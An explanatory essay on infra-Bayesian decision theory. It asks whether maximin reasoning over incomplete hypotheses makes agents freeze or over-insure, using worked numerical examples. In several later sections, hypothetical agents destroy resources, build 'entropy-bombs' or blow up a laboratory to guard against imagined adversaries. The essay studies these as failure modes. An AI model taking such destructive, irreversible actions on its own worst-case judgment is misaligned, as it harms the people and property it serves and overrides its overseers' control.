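# Does treating unmodeled features as adversarial make agents too pessimistic?

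## What does it mean to treat what a model leaves out as adversarial?

In standard Bayesian decision theory, an agent assigns a prior probability to each of its hypotheses about the environment and updates these probabilities as it makes observations. It then picks the policy (a full plan of what to do after every possible history) with the highest expected utility. Each hypothesis must fix a probability for anything the agent might ever observe. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that the researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish in 2020, drops this requirement. Its hypotheses may constrain some features of the world and leave the rest open. The agent judges a policy under such a hypothesis by the lowest expected utility the policy could have, given what the hypothesis leaves open. Statisticians and economists had already studied worst-case rules like this one for decades.

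Whether an agent does worse by treating what its model leaves out as adversarial depends on details of the rule that are easy to get wrong. We would expect it to do worse, because most of what a model leaves out, such as weather, strangers and unread files, is not working against the agent.

### Why hypotheses have to leave things out

Learning theorists call a problem realizable when the true environment is one of the agent's fully specified hypotheses. Bayesian learning does very well on such problems. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, cites the classical result that if the prior gives the true environment any positive weight, the agent's predictions eventually match what happens under the policy it follows. If the prior gives it no weight, the guarantee no longer holds, and how badly the agent does depends partly on luck.

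In Gelb's example, an observer assumes that a sequence comes from a coin with a fixed, unknown bias and estimates the chance of heads by Laplace's rule, (heads + 1) / (flips + 2). If the flips actually alternate between heads and tails, the estimate settles near 1/2, which misses the pattern but is a fair summary of it. If they instead come in runs that double in length (1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on), the observer starts each new run giving a probability of about 2/3 to the wrong face, and takes longer to recover every time.

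In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy gave two reasons to doubt that even a careful designer could include the truth among an agent's hypotheses. First, an agent that works with many hypotheses has to do more computing than any one of them requires, so it is too big to fit inside its own hypothesis space, and a world that contains the agent is bigger still. Second, self-reference creates a paradox, since an agent that learns of a prediction about its own behaviour can do the opposite.

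Other agents cause the same problem. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players who know the rules of their game but not each other's strategy. Each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. But a strategy that learns to do well against everything in the class may not belong to that class itself. In that case, at least one player faces an opponent whose strategy is outside the class they assumed.

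A reader of Gelb's essay doubted that size alone is the obstacle. One function on graphs returns the size of the largest group of mutually connected nodes, and another returns the size of the largest group with no connections at all. Both are infeasible to compute in general, yet a learner that can choose its own test graph can tell them apart with a single query. If it submits a graph of n nodes that are all connected to each other, the first function returns n and the second returns 1. Kosoy conceded the example but called such cases contrived. She finds it extremely implausible that anyone could write down a feasibly learnable class of hypotheses that contains an exact description of the universe. This has not been proved, but it is hard to see what a counterexample would look like.

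Agnostic learning is an established way to learn without realizability. The designer assumes nothing about the environment and promises only that the agent will do about as well as the best strategy on some fixed list. According to Kosoy and Pathak, this works in bandit problems (repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs) when the list is short, but it runs into impossibility results when the list is infinite. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error over long sequences of actions, it usually needs an unmanageable amount of data. Incomplete hypotheses are another way to learn without realizability.

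### Incomplete hypotheses and credal sets

An incomplete hypothesis constrains some features of the environment and leaves the others open. One example is the hypothesis that all the even-numbered bits in an infinite sequence are 0. The odd-numbered bits may be anything, including coin flips, an encrypted message, or a pattern that no computer could generate.

A completion of the hypothesis is a fully specified environment that agrees with it. "Even bits 0, odd bits all 1" and "even bits 0, odd bits from a fair coin" are both completions. The completions and their probabilistic mixtures form a credal set, meaning a closed convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that any weighted mixture of two members is also a member, and closed means that the set contains its limit points. Adding the mixtures and limit points needed to meet these conditions does not change the lowest expected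 utility over the set.

Leaving a feature open is different from treating it as random. A hypothesis might give each even bit a 0.9 probability of being 0 and leave the odd bits unconstrained. The odd bits are then subject to what economists call Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, which means there are no grounds for assigning them any particular probability. Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, describes such hypotheses as a hybrid of ordinary probability and Knightian uncertainty.

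With incomplete hypotheses, the truth only has to lie inside one of the credal sets on the agent's list, rather than be on the list itself. Kosoy calls this condition partial realizability. Unlike distinct complete hypotheses, several incomplete ones can be true of the same world. For example, the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, numbered from zero, satisfies "even bits are 0", "odd bits are 1" and their conjunction. The conjunction adds constraints, so its credal set lies inside those of the other two, which makes it a refinement of them.

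### The rule for a single hypothesis

To act on an incomplete hypothesis the agent needs a way to rank policies when each has many possible expected utilities, one for every distribution in the credal set. Maximin expected utility ranks them by the lowest. For a credal set C, the best achievable value is

V = max over policies π of [ min over distributions μ in C of the expected utility of π under μ ]

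This number is the hypothesis's guaranteed value, since the policy that attains it secures at least that much expected utility in every completion.

Suppose the agent plays a guessing game on the first 100 bits. A right guess scores 1, a wrong guess scores -1, and a pass scores 0. Under the even-bits hypothesis, the maximin agent guesses 0 on the fifty even bits and scores 50. On the odd bits, any definite guess is wrong in some completion, and choosing by a private coin toss has an expected score of 0. So the agent can do no better than pass on the odd bits, and its guaranteed total is 50.

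The agent knows everything about half of the bits and nothing about the rest. An example with partial knowledge shows more of how the rule works. On AXRP, Kosoy's simplest illustration of a credal set was an interval of probabilities, from 0.30 to 0.45, for a single event. Suppose the agent can bet 1 at even odds, either on the event or against it, or decline to bet. If the event has probability p, a bet on it has an expected gain of 2p − 1, and a bet against it has an expected gain of 1 − 2p.

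| Choice | Expected gain if p = 0.30 | Expected gain if p = 0.45 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the event | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Bet against the event | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A maximin agent bets the full amount against the event, for an expected gain of at least 0.1. Betting half as much would halve that minimum.

Maximin expected utility takes its minimum over expected utilities, not over outcomes. Within each distribution, good and bad luck average out as usual, and the agent is cautious only about which distribution is right. Much of the debate about pessimism rests on the mistaken assumption that the agent looks at the worst possible outcome. For someone who bets against the event, the worst outcome is that it occurs and the stake is lost. A rule that compared worst outcomes would therefore decline both bets, even if the chance of winning were 99%. In the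 version of the bits hypothesis where each even bit is 0 with probability 0.9, guessing 0 on all fifty could lose 50, but maximin expected utility values those guesses at 40 because their expected gain is 40 in every completion.

In the table, the worst case for the bet on the event is p = 0.30, while the worst case for the bet against it is p = 0.45. The agent therefore doesn't use a single probability to evaluate both bets. The rule takes the minimum after the policy is fixed, so the minimizing distribution can differ between policies. It treats the open features as adversarial in the sense that it assumes, for each policy separately, that they are bad for that policy, without assuming that the world is bad in general.

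How much this matters depends on the width and location of the credal set. With the interval from 0.30 to 0.45, an agent that took the midpoint as its probability would also bet against the event, but would expect to gain 0.25 rather than 0.1. If the interval runs from 0.30 to 0.60, the expected gain ranges from −0.2 to 0.4 for the bet against the event and from −0.4 to 0.2 for the bet on it, so maximin declines both. The midpoint agent, at 0.45, still bets against. For a simple bet like this one, maximin changes behaviour only when the credal set includes probabilities on both sides of the point where the bet turns from good to bad.

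### Who is Murphy?

Infra-Bayesians call the minimum in the rule "Murphy" and picture an opponent who reads the agent's policy and then picks the worst completion the hypothesis allows. The picture is useful for proofs, and Kosoy and Pathak build it into their formal set-up. An adversary secretly fixes a true hypothesis at the start. In each round, the learner chooses an option, the adversary picks any distribution the hypothesis permits for that option, and the learner sees an outcome drawn from it. The learner's benchmark is the guaranteed value of the true hypothesis, which is what an agent could secure if it knew the hypothesis but not the adversary's choices.

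None of this requires an opponent to exist. A guarantee that holds against an adversary restricted to a certain set holds for everything in the set, including a world that is indifferent to the agent. In a more favorable world, the agent gets at least as much in expectation. So for the guarantee, the adversary is just a vivid way to say "in every completion". The objection about pessimism has to be about the minimum's other role, choosing the policy. Imagining an opponent there changes what the agent does, since it will pass on fifty odd bits that nobody is controlling.

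Sometimes what a model leaves out really is an adversary. In a thought experiment that Gelb presents, a powerful predictor named Omega chooses which of two yes-or-no questions to ask a player. Each has a probability of 1/2 of "yes". The player gains 1.1 for a right answer, loses 1 for a wrong one, and may refuse to bet. Bob, a Bayesian, treats the answer as a fair coin flip whichever question Omega asks, so he expects to gain 0.05 a round and always bets. But he would be right about both questions only a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, Omega can foresee a question he will get wrong and ask it. Bob therefore loses an average of 0.475 a round (0.25 × 1.1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475).

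Ingrid, the infra-Bayesian, leaves open how Omega chooses. However she bets, some method of choosing would make her lose, so she refuses to bet and keeps her money. Gelb argues that Bob can escape only by adopting a strange picture of causation in which his answer influences the truth. Bob might prefer to add a hypothesis about how Omega selects questions, but he would then have to model something that is modelling him, which brings back the problem of size. The example strongly supports worst-case reasoning about features that respond to the agent, but gives less support for using it on features that respond to nothing.

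### The average outside the minimum

So far the agent has had one hypothesis. An infra-Bayesian agent has many, with a prior over them, and this changes its behaviour more than any other part of the theory. As Kosoy explained on AXRP, the score of a policy is an ordinary expectation over hypotheses of the minimum within each:

score(π) = w₁ · m₁(π) + w₂ · m₂(π) + …

Here wᵢ is the prior weight of hypothesis i, and mᵢ(π) is the lowest expected utility of π over that hypothesis's credal set. Murphy chooses the completion but not the hypothesis.

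The difference shows up in the 100-bit example when the agent has two hypotheses. The loose one is the earlier "even bits 0, odd bits anything", with weight 0.9. The tight one refines it to "even bits 0, odd bits all 1", with weight 0.1. Every policy in the table guesses 0 on the even bits.

| What the agent does on odd bits | Lowest value, loose hypothesis | Value, tight hypothesis | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
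| Always pass | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always guess 1 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Guess 1 until the first miss, then pass | 49 | 100 | 54.1 |

The best of the three is to try the optimistic guess and drop it after one failure. Trying loses at most 1 if the odd bits are adversarial and gains 50 if the tight hypothesis is right, so it beats passing whenever the tight hypothesis has a weight above 1/51, or about 2%. An agent that took a single minimum over everything it considered possible would never try, because the tight hypothesis's credal set lies inside the loose one's, so including it would not change the minimum.

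*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of combining hypotheses. A classical mixture averages them using prior weights, while a Knightian mixture combines the sets without weights and takes the minimum over the whole collection. The theory allows both, nested in any order, so the agent's designer must decide which uncertainties to weight and which to treat as adversarial. The agent Kosoy and Appel describe is far less pessimistic than one that puts everything into a single Knightian mixture, which is what "worst case" may suggest to some readers.

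The full theory also represents beliefs with infradistributions, which are more general than credal sets. An infradistribution is equivalent to a rule that assigns an expected value to every payoff function. The rule must be monotone (a payoff that is better everywhere never gets a lower value) and concave (a mixture of two payoffs is worth at least the corresponding mixture of their values). Credal sets are the simplest kind of infradistribution, which infra-Bayesians call crisp. Kosoy and Appel needed the extra generality so that an agent would keep to its original plan after updating on evidence.

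### Where the rule came from

In his 1950 book on statistical decision functions, the statistician Abraham Wald developed the rule of choosing procedures by their worst expected loss. He did not explain why a rational person might follow it. *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) supplied an explanation by starting from preferences between acts. Its central axiom, uncertainty aversion, holds that if someone is indifferent between two acts, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. For example, if an urn holds red and black balls in unknown proportions, a prize for red and the same prize for black may seem equally unattractive, but letting a fair coin decide which colour to back gives an even chance of the prize whatever the urn contains. Another axiom weakens the independence condition of expected utility theory by requiring preferences between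 two acts to survive mixing both with the same third act only when that third act has a constant payoff.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person's preferences satisfy these axioms, along with standard requirements such as completeness and continuity, exactly when the person ranks acts by their minimum expected utility over some closed convex set of probability distributions. The size of that set depends on the person's preferences. The theorem therefore shows that maximin is a coherent way to choose, but it doesn't show how much an agent ought to leave open. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a claim about the world, so in infra-Bayesianism that question must have an answer.

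The term "credal set" comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi, and Peter Walley built a general theory of imprecise probability around such sets. Kosoy told AXRP that she had only vaguely heard of this work when she began. Her 2017 paper, which covered forecasting without actions, proved that a forecaster with a countable list of incomplete hypotheses can make its predictions converge to every true one, even if something responds to the forecasts by choosing what the hypotheses leave unspecified. Her 2020 sequence of posts with Appel extended the idea to agents that act, and Kosoy considers this link between imprecise probability and reinforcement learning to be the new part. Her *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) worked out the case of repeated choices among options, and her paper with Pathak gave a version of it that a computer can solve efficiently. Aryal and colleagues recently presented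 what they describe as the first working implementation, which handles only small problems where the environment has no changing state.

### What "too pessimistic" can mean

People who call this way of deciding too pessimistic can mean at least three different things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another.

One worry is that the agent will act badly. It might freeze, because every action has some completion in which it turns out terribly, or it might spend absurd amounts on protection. Suppose the agent loses 1 for each odd bit that comes up 1, and can insure against this for 0.9 a bit. If the even-bits hypothesis is its only one, it will pay 45 to insure 50 odd bits against a possible loss of 50, even though it has no reason to think any of them will be 1.

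Another complaint is that the agent misses gains. If the odd bits all turn out to be 1, an agent that passes on them ends with 50 points when it could have had 100. It misses the other 50 without suffering any harm or putting any resources into defence.

The last complaint is more about what the theory guarantees than about how the agent behaves. Once an agent has learned a true hypothesis, it can be sure of getting at least the value that hypothesis guarantees, but that value may be tiny. If the only true hypothesis on its list left all 100 bits open, the guaranteed value in the guessing game would be zero, and a theorem that the agent does at least that well would be correct but useless. The agent might still do well in practice, but nobody could prove in advance that it would.

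## Does an agent that expects the worst freeze or take extreme precautions?

Much of the argument about freezing and extreme precautions took place in the comments on *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, the post that opened Kosoy and Appel's 2020 sequence. In the post, they give only a brief reason for planning around the worst case, which is that an agent has no probability distribution over the environments in a credal set, so it "might as well go with the maximin policy". Several readers replied with examples of how badly such an agent might behave.

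The examples involve two different failures. In one, every policy has the same worst case, so the agent freezes because it has no reason to prefer any of them. In the other, precautions improve the worst case, and the agent takes them even when they require absurd sacrifices. The prior over hypotheses almost completely prevents freezing, provided that policies differ in their worst cases under at least one hypothesis. It prevents extreme precautions only if the agent gives enough weight to hypotheses under which the danger is absent or small.

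### A stroke in the next few seconds

One reader pointed out that a worst case can be arbitrarily far from an average one. For example, in the worst case a person has a stroke within seconds and dies, but nobody chooses plans by how well they turn out if that happens. The reader granted that a worst-case guarantee might be reassuring, but found it suspicious to choose policies by their worst case.

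Kosoy replied that a hypothesis in the agent's prior can cap the probability of a stroke, and that an agent that learns this hypothesis will plan accordingly. A stroke remains possible but has little effect on the expected utility.

Suppose a day at work is worth 10 and a day in a hospital waiting room is worth 0. A stroke subtracts 1,000 at work and 400 in the waiting room, where treatment starts at once. The hypothesis allows any daily probability of a stroke from 0 up to some limit q. The worst case for both plans is a probability of q, so the agent compares 10 − 1,000q with −400q and goes to work whenever q is below 1/60. If q is 1 in 10,000, work scores 9.9 and the waiting room scores −0.04. If the hypothesis sets no limit, q is 1 and the scores are −990 and −400, so the agent sits in the waiting room.

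In this example the maximin agent acts just like a Bayesian who is certain that the risk is q. That is harmless when q is close to the real risk, but ridiculous when q is 1. The reply therefore works for an agent that has a hypothesis that puts a low limit on the risk and gives that hypothesis enough weight.

Kosoy said that the theory assumes the worst only of what is "not only unknown but unknowable". She compared this to logic, where someone reasoning from a set of axioms can rely only on what holds in every structure that satisfies them. Likewise, the agent gets every gain that it could prove from what it knows. But what is unknowable depends on the agent's list of hypotheses. An agent whose list includes a hypothesis that limits the risk of a stroke could easily learn that strokes are rare, but an agent without one can never learn this, however many healthy days it observes.

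The reader also objected that if the truth may lie outside everything the agent considers, the agent doesn't know the real worst case any more than it knows the average one. Kosoy replied mainly by criticizing the use of averages. Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that favors simple hypotheses, assumes that the universe is simple. But no computer can run it, so a universe simple enough for the method could not contain it. A version that a computer could run would have to assume that the universe is also easy to compute, which Kosoy thinks is false. Her alternative assumes only that the universe has some properties that are simple and easy to compute.

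This explains why she distrusts an average over complete descriptions, but the reader was right about the minimum, which covers only the credal sets on the list. A world outside all of them can be worse than any minimum the agent has calculated. A designer could add the hypothesis that anything may happen, which is always true because its credal set contains every possible world, but it would give the agent no guarantee.

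### Knowing only that the next position is legal

A second reader described a chess player who knows only that the next position will be a valid one. Whatever move the player makes, a position in which the player has just been checkmated is valid. The worst case is therefore the same for every move, so maximin ranks a good move and a blunder equally. The reader found the same problem in a string of bits where every other bit must be 0. Whichever bit the agent flips, the worst case over the unconstrained bits stays the same.

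When all moves tie, maximin counts every one of them as optimal, including resignation. This agent therefore doesn't freeze, but its decision rule gives it no basis for choosing a move, which is about as bad as freezing if the goal is competent chess.

Taking the minimum doesn't by itself cause the problem. Traditional chess programs also assume that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for them, and they play extremely well. Their hypothesis is tighter, because it only allows positions that the opponent can reach from the current one in a single legal move. Under that hypothesis, a move that leaves the queen hanging has a worse minimum than a move that protects it. Similarly, the reader had noticed that if only one bit can change per time step, the agent's choice does affect what can go wrong next.

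One of the theory's developers agreed that "the position must be valid" is too loose to produce interesting behavior, but said an agent would normally mix it with other hypotheses. Suppose the chess player gives a weight of 0.9 to "the next position is valid" and 0.1 to "the opponent makes one legal move". Every move has the same value under the first hypothesis, so the second determines which move the player chooses, despite its smaller weight, and the player plays ordinary cautious chess.

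### Why a hopeless hypothesis drops out

The argument behind this defense is short. Suppose an agent gives a weight of 0.95 to the hypothesis "things are normal" and 0.05 to "anything may happen". Write N(π) for the lowest expected utility of policy π if things are normal. If anything may happen, every policy has some completion in which it leads to the worst possible result, so its lowest value is a constant, c, that doesn't depend on the policy. The score is

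score(π) = 0.95 · N(π) + 0.05 · c

For any two policies π and π′, the constant cancels:

score(π) − score(π′) = 0.95 · [N(π) − N(π′)]

The agent therefore ranks policies exactly as it would if it were certain that things were normal. The weight of 0.05 doesn't affect the ranking. Even with a weight of 0.99 on "anything may happen", the differences between scores shrink to a hundredth of their former size, but the order stays the same. The value of c doesn't affect the order either. As the chess reader put it, choosing between −1,000,000 and −999,999 is the same as choosing between 0 and 1.

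In another thread under the post, a reader applied this argument to an agent that plays slot machines in a room where a meteor might crash through the ceiling at any moment. The reader proposed that the agent ignore the meteor and count only its winnings, and noted that it is hard to say whether this would be optimistic or pessimistic. Ignoring part of the world is optimistic if that part can only make things worse, but pessimistic if it contains a large space full of better games.

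The reply was that an infra-Bayesian agent already does something like this. It can assign 95% probability to the slot machines working as usual and 5% to "anything could happen, including the meteor". Under the second hypothesis, every action gets the score of being dead, so the hypothesis doesn't affect which action the agent chooses. A hypothesis on which a meteor of bliss makes everything wonderful forever wouldn't affect the choice either, because every action would again get the same score.

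The two machines tie in the worst case even if the meteor's fall depends on which one the agent plays. Some completions have the meteor fall only if the agent plays the left-hand machine, and others only if it plays the right-hand one. Since the hypothesis allows both, each machine has a completion in which playing it is fatal.

All of this depends on the weights. If the agent combines "things are normal" and "anything may happen" in a single Knightian mixture, every policy scores c, so the agent's knowledge of the slot machines can't help it choose. The same happens to an agent whose only hypothesis is that anything may happen. Its score has no other term to break the tie, and the developers' replies don't offer a solution for this case.

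### Tearful goodbyes

The reader who brought up the meteor wasn't satisfied, because a meteor doesn't make everything equally pointless. Someone about to die can still enjoy the time left or say goodbye. If these have even slightly better worst cases than gambling, a maximin agent might spend a lot of time on them.

According to the reply, the reader was right about an agent with full Knightian uncertainty over whether the meteor will come. The result is different for an agent that assigns ordinary probabilities to two hypotheses, one that leaves open whether the meteor will come and one on which it almost certainly won't. The invented numbers below show the difference. The single minimum uses full Knightian uncertainty about the meteor, while the weighted score gives 0.05 to the first hypothesis and 0.95 to the second, a normal evening.

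| Plan for the evening | Value if normal | Lowest value if the meteor is open | Single minimum | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.950 |
| Say goodbyes all evening | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.290 |
| Phone parents, then gamble | 0.999 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.952 |

With a single minimum, the agent spends the evening on goodbyes and gives up 70% of a normal evening's value. With weights, it makes a phone call and then gambles. The reply also predicted this, giving the example of calling one's parents as a precaution that gives up so little that the agent would take it anyway.

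The weights also limit how much the agent will sacrifice. Let d be the largest difference between any two plans in their lowest value when the meteor is open. The agent picks a plan that is worse on a normal evening only if 0.95 times the loss is no more than 0.05 times the improvement in the worst case. The loss on a normal evening is therefore at most 0.05d/0.95, or d/19. In the table, d is 0.1, so the agent gives up at most about half a percent of a normal evening's value.

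The limit would be d if the two weights were equal and 19d if they were reversed. A hypothesis's weight matters a great deal unless every policy has exactly the same value under that hypothesis, in which case the weight has no effect.

### Burning energy so that an enemy cannot use it

The chess reader then asked what kind of constraint would give the agent a real choice, and settled on rules that use up resources. For example, each time anyone flips a bit, one of the first four bits might have to change from 1 to 0. Any bit the agent flips then leaves Murphy with fewer flips. This led to the worrying conclusion that an agent that improves its worst case by using up resources seems to have a reason to destroy them.

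In the reader's most extreme version, a hidden superintelligence has aims exactly opposed to the agent's. It would need energy to do harm, so the agent could protect itself by wasting as much energy as possible. The reader thought that preventing the most harmful possible act should be worth as much as enabling the most helpful one, and concluded that the agent might build "entropy-bombs".

The developer replied that people who picture Murphy as a real enemy confuse very different hypotheses. "You lose whatever you do" doesn't affect the agent's choice, but "the more energy is available, the worse things can get" does, because some actions do better than others under it. This correction is fair, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the second hypothesis corresponds to a valid credal set. An agent that takes a minimum over that set will favor burning energy whether or not anyone pictures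 an enemy. The developer accepted this and worked out when the agent would burn energy.

Suppose acting normally yields 1 if things are normal and 0 if harm scales with available energy, while burning the energy yields 0.2 in both cases. Let w be the weight on "things are normal" and 1 − w the weight on the other hypothesis.

| Policy | Value if things are normal | Lowest value if harm scales with energy | Score |
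|---|---|---|---|
| Act normally | 1 | 0 | w |
| Burn energy | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The agent acts normally exactly when w, the weight it gives to "normal", is greater than 0.2. An agent that is 95% confident that things are normal therefore leaves its energy alone, and so does one that gives "normal" a weight of only 0.25.

Other precautions have other thresholds. If a precaution yields a when things are normal and b when harm scales with energy, its score is wa + (1 − w)b. Acting normally is better when

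w(1 − a) > (1 − w)b

The left side is what the agent loses by taking the precaution in a normal world, times the weight of that world. The right side is what the agent gains by taking it under the threatening hypothesis, times the weight of that hypothesis. Solving for w gives w > b / (1 − a + b).

| Precaution | a | b | Weight on "normal" needed to skip it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn the energy, with little effect | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
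| Burn the energy | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Burn a small part of it | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| Lock the fuel store | 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.952 |
| Lock it with a very good lock | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.989 |

With a weight of 0.95 on "normal", the agent does not burn any energy, but it does lock the fuel store. That is sensible enough, but a suspicious agent could think of a small precaution against each of a thousand threats, and together these might use a lot of resources.

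The prior limits how much an agent gives up for all its precautions together. Diffractor and Vanessa assume that utility is bounded and rescale it to run from 0 to 1, so no set of precautions can raise the lowest value under any hypothesis by more than 1. By the same reasoning as with the goodbyes, an agent with a weight of 0.95 on "normal" gives up at most 0.05/0.95 of the utility scale in a normal world, or about 5%, however many threats share the other 0.05. Whether that is a large loss depends on the range of outcomes the scale covers.

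The developer also doubted that a real agent would choose between burning everything and doing nothing. It would probably act normally and burn energy only if things started to go wrong. Suppose this policy yields 1 if things are normal and 0.1 if they aren't, because some damage happens before the agent reacts. Its score is 0.1 + 0.9w, which is higher than w, the score for acting normally throughout, unless w is 1. It is also higher than 0.2 whenever w is above 1/9, so waiting lowers the threshold for leaving the energy alone from 0.2 to about 0.11. Waiting helps only if the first sign of trouble isn't already a trap.

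### Pascal's mugging

The chess reader wondered whether the energy example was just a case of Pascal's mugging. In that thought experiment, a stranger demands someone's wallet and threatens to cause an astronomical amount of suffering if they refuse. The threat is almost certainly empty, but the stranger can always name a larger amount of suffering. If the victim's doubts don't grow as fast as the threat, handing over the wallet eventually has the higher expected utility.

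The energy example behaves the same way when the stakes rise. Suppose that acting normally under the threatening hypothesis yields −L instead of 0, where L is a large number. Acting normally then scores w − L(1 − w), while burning energy still scores 0.2. The agent acts normally only if the weight on the threatening hypothesis, 1 − w, is below 0.8/(1 + L). That threshold is 8% for L = 9, 0.08% for L = 999, and less than one in a million for L = 999,999. Very few designers could be confident that their prior gave every such threat less weight than that.

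Rescaling utility to run from 0 to 1 doesn't solve the problem. If the scale has to cover a loss of 999,999, an ordinary good day, worth 1 on the old scale, is a millionth of the new one. The earlier limit of 5% of the scale would let the agent sacrifice the equivalent of more than 50,000 good days. Bounding utility stops the stranger from raising the threat forever, but a Bayesian can adopt the same bound.

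An ordinary Bayesian with the same prior is in much the same position. Suppose it assigns weight w to a normal world and 1 − w to a world that contains a hostile superintelligence, with the payoffs from the first energy table. The scores are again w and 0.2, so the threshold is again w = 0.2. The developer made a similar comparison with AIXI, a theoretical Bayesian agent that considers every computable environment. Suppose that under each hypothesis in the prior, any deviation from one exact sequence of actions leads to ruin. If the agent follows the sequence for hypothesis i, it gets about 1 under that hypothesis and about 0 under all the others, so its score is about wᵢ. It therefore follows the sequence for whichever hypothesis has the most weight, and so would AIXI.

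The chess reader noted that for every action X there is a hypothesis in which a hidden superintelligence punishes X. If these hypotheses all have equal weight and threaten equal harm, they lower every action's score by the same amount, so the threats cancel. But a slight imbalance, multiplied by a large enough threat, can still determine what the agent does. This problem comes from combining expected utility with extreme stakes, not from taking the minimum within each hypothesis.

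### A particle that the agent does not understand

The last example shows where the minimum does make a difference. A third reader worried about sets of possibilities that are narrow enough for the agent to succeed but broad enough that it has to spend resources fighting an imaginary adversary. Suppose an agent understands all of physics except for one fundamental particle. Someone runs an experiment on the particle and processes the data on a badly programmed, insecure computer. The agent can't rule out that the data will exploit a flaw in the program and take over the machine, so it assumes the computer is now running a hostile superintelligence and blows up the laboratory.

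The reader made a similar complaint about pseudorandom numbers, which look random but are generated by a short program. The reader argued that an agent with Knightian uncertainty would treat them as the work of a hostile superintelligence until someone proved otherwise. The reply was that no efficient algorithm can tell a good pseudorandom sequence from a truly random one, and this also applies to an infra-Bayesian agent with limited computing power. If one of the agent's hypotheses is that the numbers come from fair coin flips, no efficient test will give it a reason to reject that hypothesis.

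The claim that the agent would treat the particle as an adversary was rejected outright, again because of the prior. Infra-Bayesian agents don't start with Knightian uncertainty about everything and then gradually reduce it. An update can either increase or decrease this uncertainty.

A prior can keep the agent from destroying the laboratory only if at least one of its hypotheses limits what the particle can do. Suppose the payoffs are the same as for burning energy. Running the experiment yields 1 if the data are harmless and 0 in the worst case, while blowing up the laboratory yields 0.2 either way. If one hypothesis rules out the data taking over the computer and has a weight above 0.2, the agent leaves the laboratory intact. But if every hypothesis describes the rest of physics well and leaves the particle's behavior completely open, each has a completion in which the data take over the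 computer, and the agent destroys the laboratory however it divides its weight among them.

One skeptic of the theory suspects that the laws in an infra-Bayesian agent's hypotheses would have to be unfeasibly detailed for the agent to work well. The particle example makes this more plausible, because a single gap shared by all the hypotheses is enough to cause trouble. But the agent doesn't need a theory of the particle to fill the gap. A rough hypothesis that detector readings follow stable frequencies and never contain working attack code might be enough.

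The agent will still favor precautions that sacrifice little, such as unplugging the computer from the network, which a cautious laboratory might well do too. If unplugging yields 0.99 when the data are harmless and 0.9 when they may be anything, the agent does it unless the harmless hypothesis has a weight above 0.989.

The particle example also shows how the infra-Bayesian agent differs from a Bayesian with the same weights. Suppose both give 0.1 to "the data are harmless" and 0.9 to "the data may be anything". For the infra-Bayesian agent, running the experiment scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, so it blows up the laboratory, which scores 0.2. The Bayesian has to assign probabilities to the possible data under the second hypothesis. If it gives hostile data a probability of 0.01 and harmless data 0.99, running the experiment scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.991. It would blow up the laboratory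 only if it gave hostile data a probability above 8/9 under that hypothesis. The infra-Bayesian agent can blow up the laboratory without believing an attack is likely, as long as the hypotheses that allow one have enough total weight.

This makes the prior harder to choose than it looks. If a designer weighted each hypothesis by how likely it is to be true, "the data may be anything" would get a weight of 1, because it is true in every possible world, and the more useful hypotheses would get nothing. The developer instead described the prior as a lottery that selects the constraint Murphy has to obey. On this reading, a weight of 0.9 on "the data may be anything" means a 90% chance that nothing prevents the worst, which few people would say about a particle just because they don't understand it.

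## Why not average over the possible completions instead?

The Bayesian in the laboratory example left the building standing because it gave hostile data a probability of 1%, even though its hypothesis did not specify that probability. To average over the completions of an incomplete hypothesis, a Bayesian has to assign probabilities like this one to all of them. This merges the completions into one fully specified environment, and the Bayesian picks the policy with the highest expected utility there. With sensible probabilities, the agent gives up very little to guard against completions that nobody has a reason to expect.

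Averaging over the possible completions changes both the agent's beliefs, by replacing a set of distributions with a single one, and its decision rule, by replacing the minimum with an expectation. Infra-Bayesians mostly object to the single distribution and their critics mostly object to the minimum, so an argument against one can succeed without settling whether the other is justified.

### A bet on one odd bit

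Suppose a hypothesis limits the chance that a certain odd bit is 1 to between 0.45 and 0.70. Someone offers the agent an even-odds bet, with a stake of 1, on either value of the bit.

| Choice | Expected gain if the chance is 0.45 | Expected gain if the chance is 0.70 | Lowest | Even average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on 1 | −0.10 | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.15 |
| Bet on 0 | 0.10 | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.15 |
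| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The maximin agent declines the bet, so it neither gains nor loses anything. An agent that spreads its probability evenly over the interval gives the bit a 0.575 chance of being 1, so it bets on 1 and expects to gain 0.15. If the chance is really 0.45, the bottom of the interval, it will lose an average of 0.10 a bet, or about 100 over 1,000 bets. But the bet is favorable over four fifths of the interval, and at the top the agent would gain about 400 over the same number of bets.

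The economists James Dow and Sérgio Werlang proved a general version of this in 1992. An investor who is averse to this kind of uncertainty has a range of prices at which they will neither buy an asset nor sell it short. If a ticket pays 1 when the bit is 1, the maximin agent buys it only below 0.45 and sells it only above 0.70. An even-odds bet on 1 amounts to buying two tickets at 0.50 each, a price at which the agent doesn't trade. For a Bayesian who cares only about expected gains, the range shrinks to a single price, 0.575.

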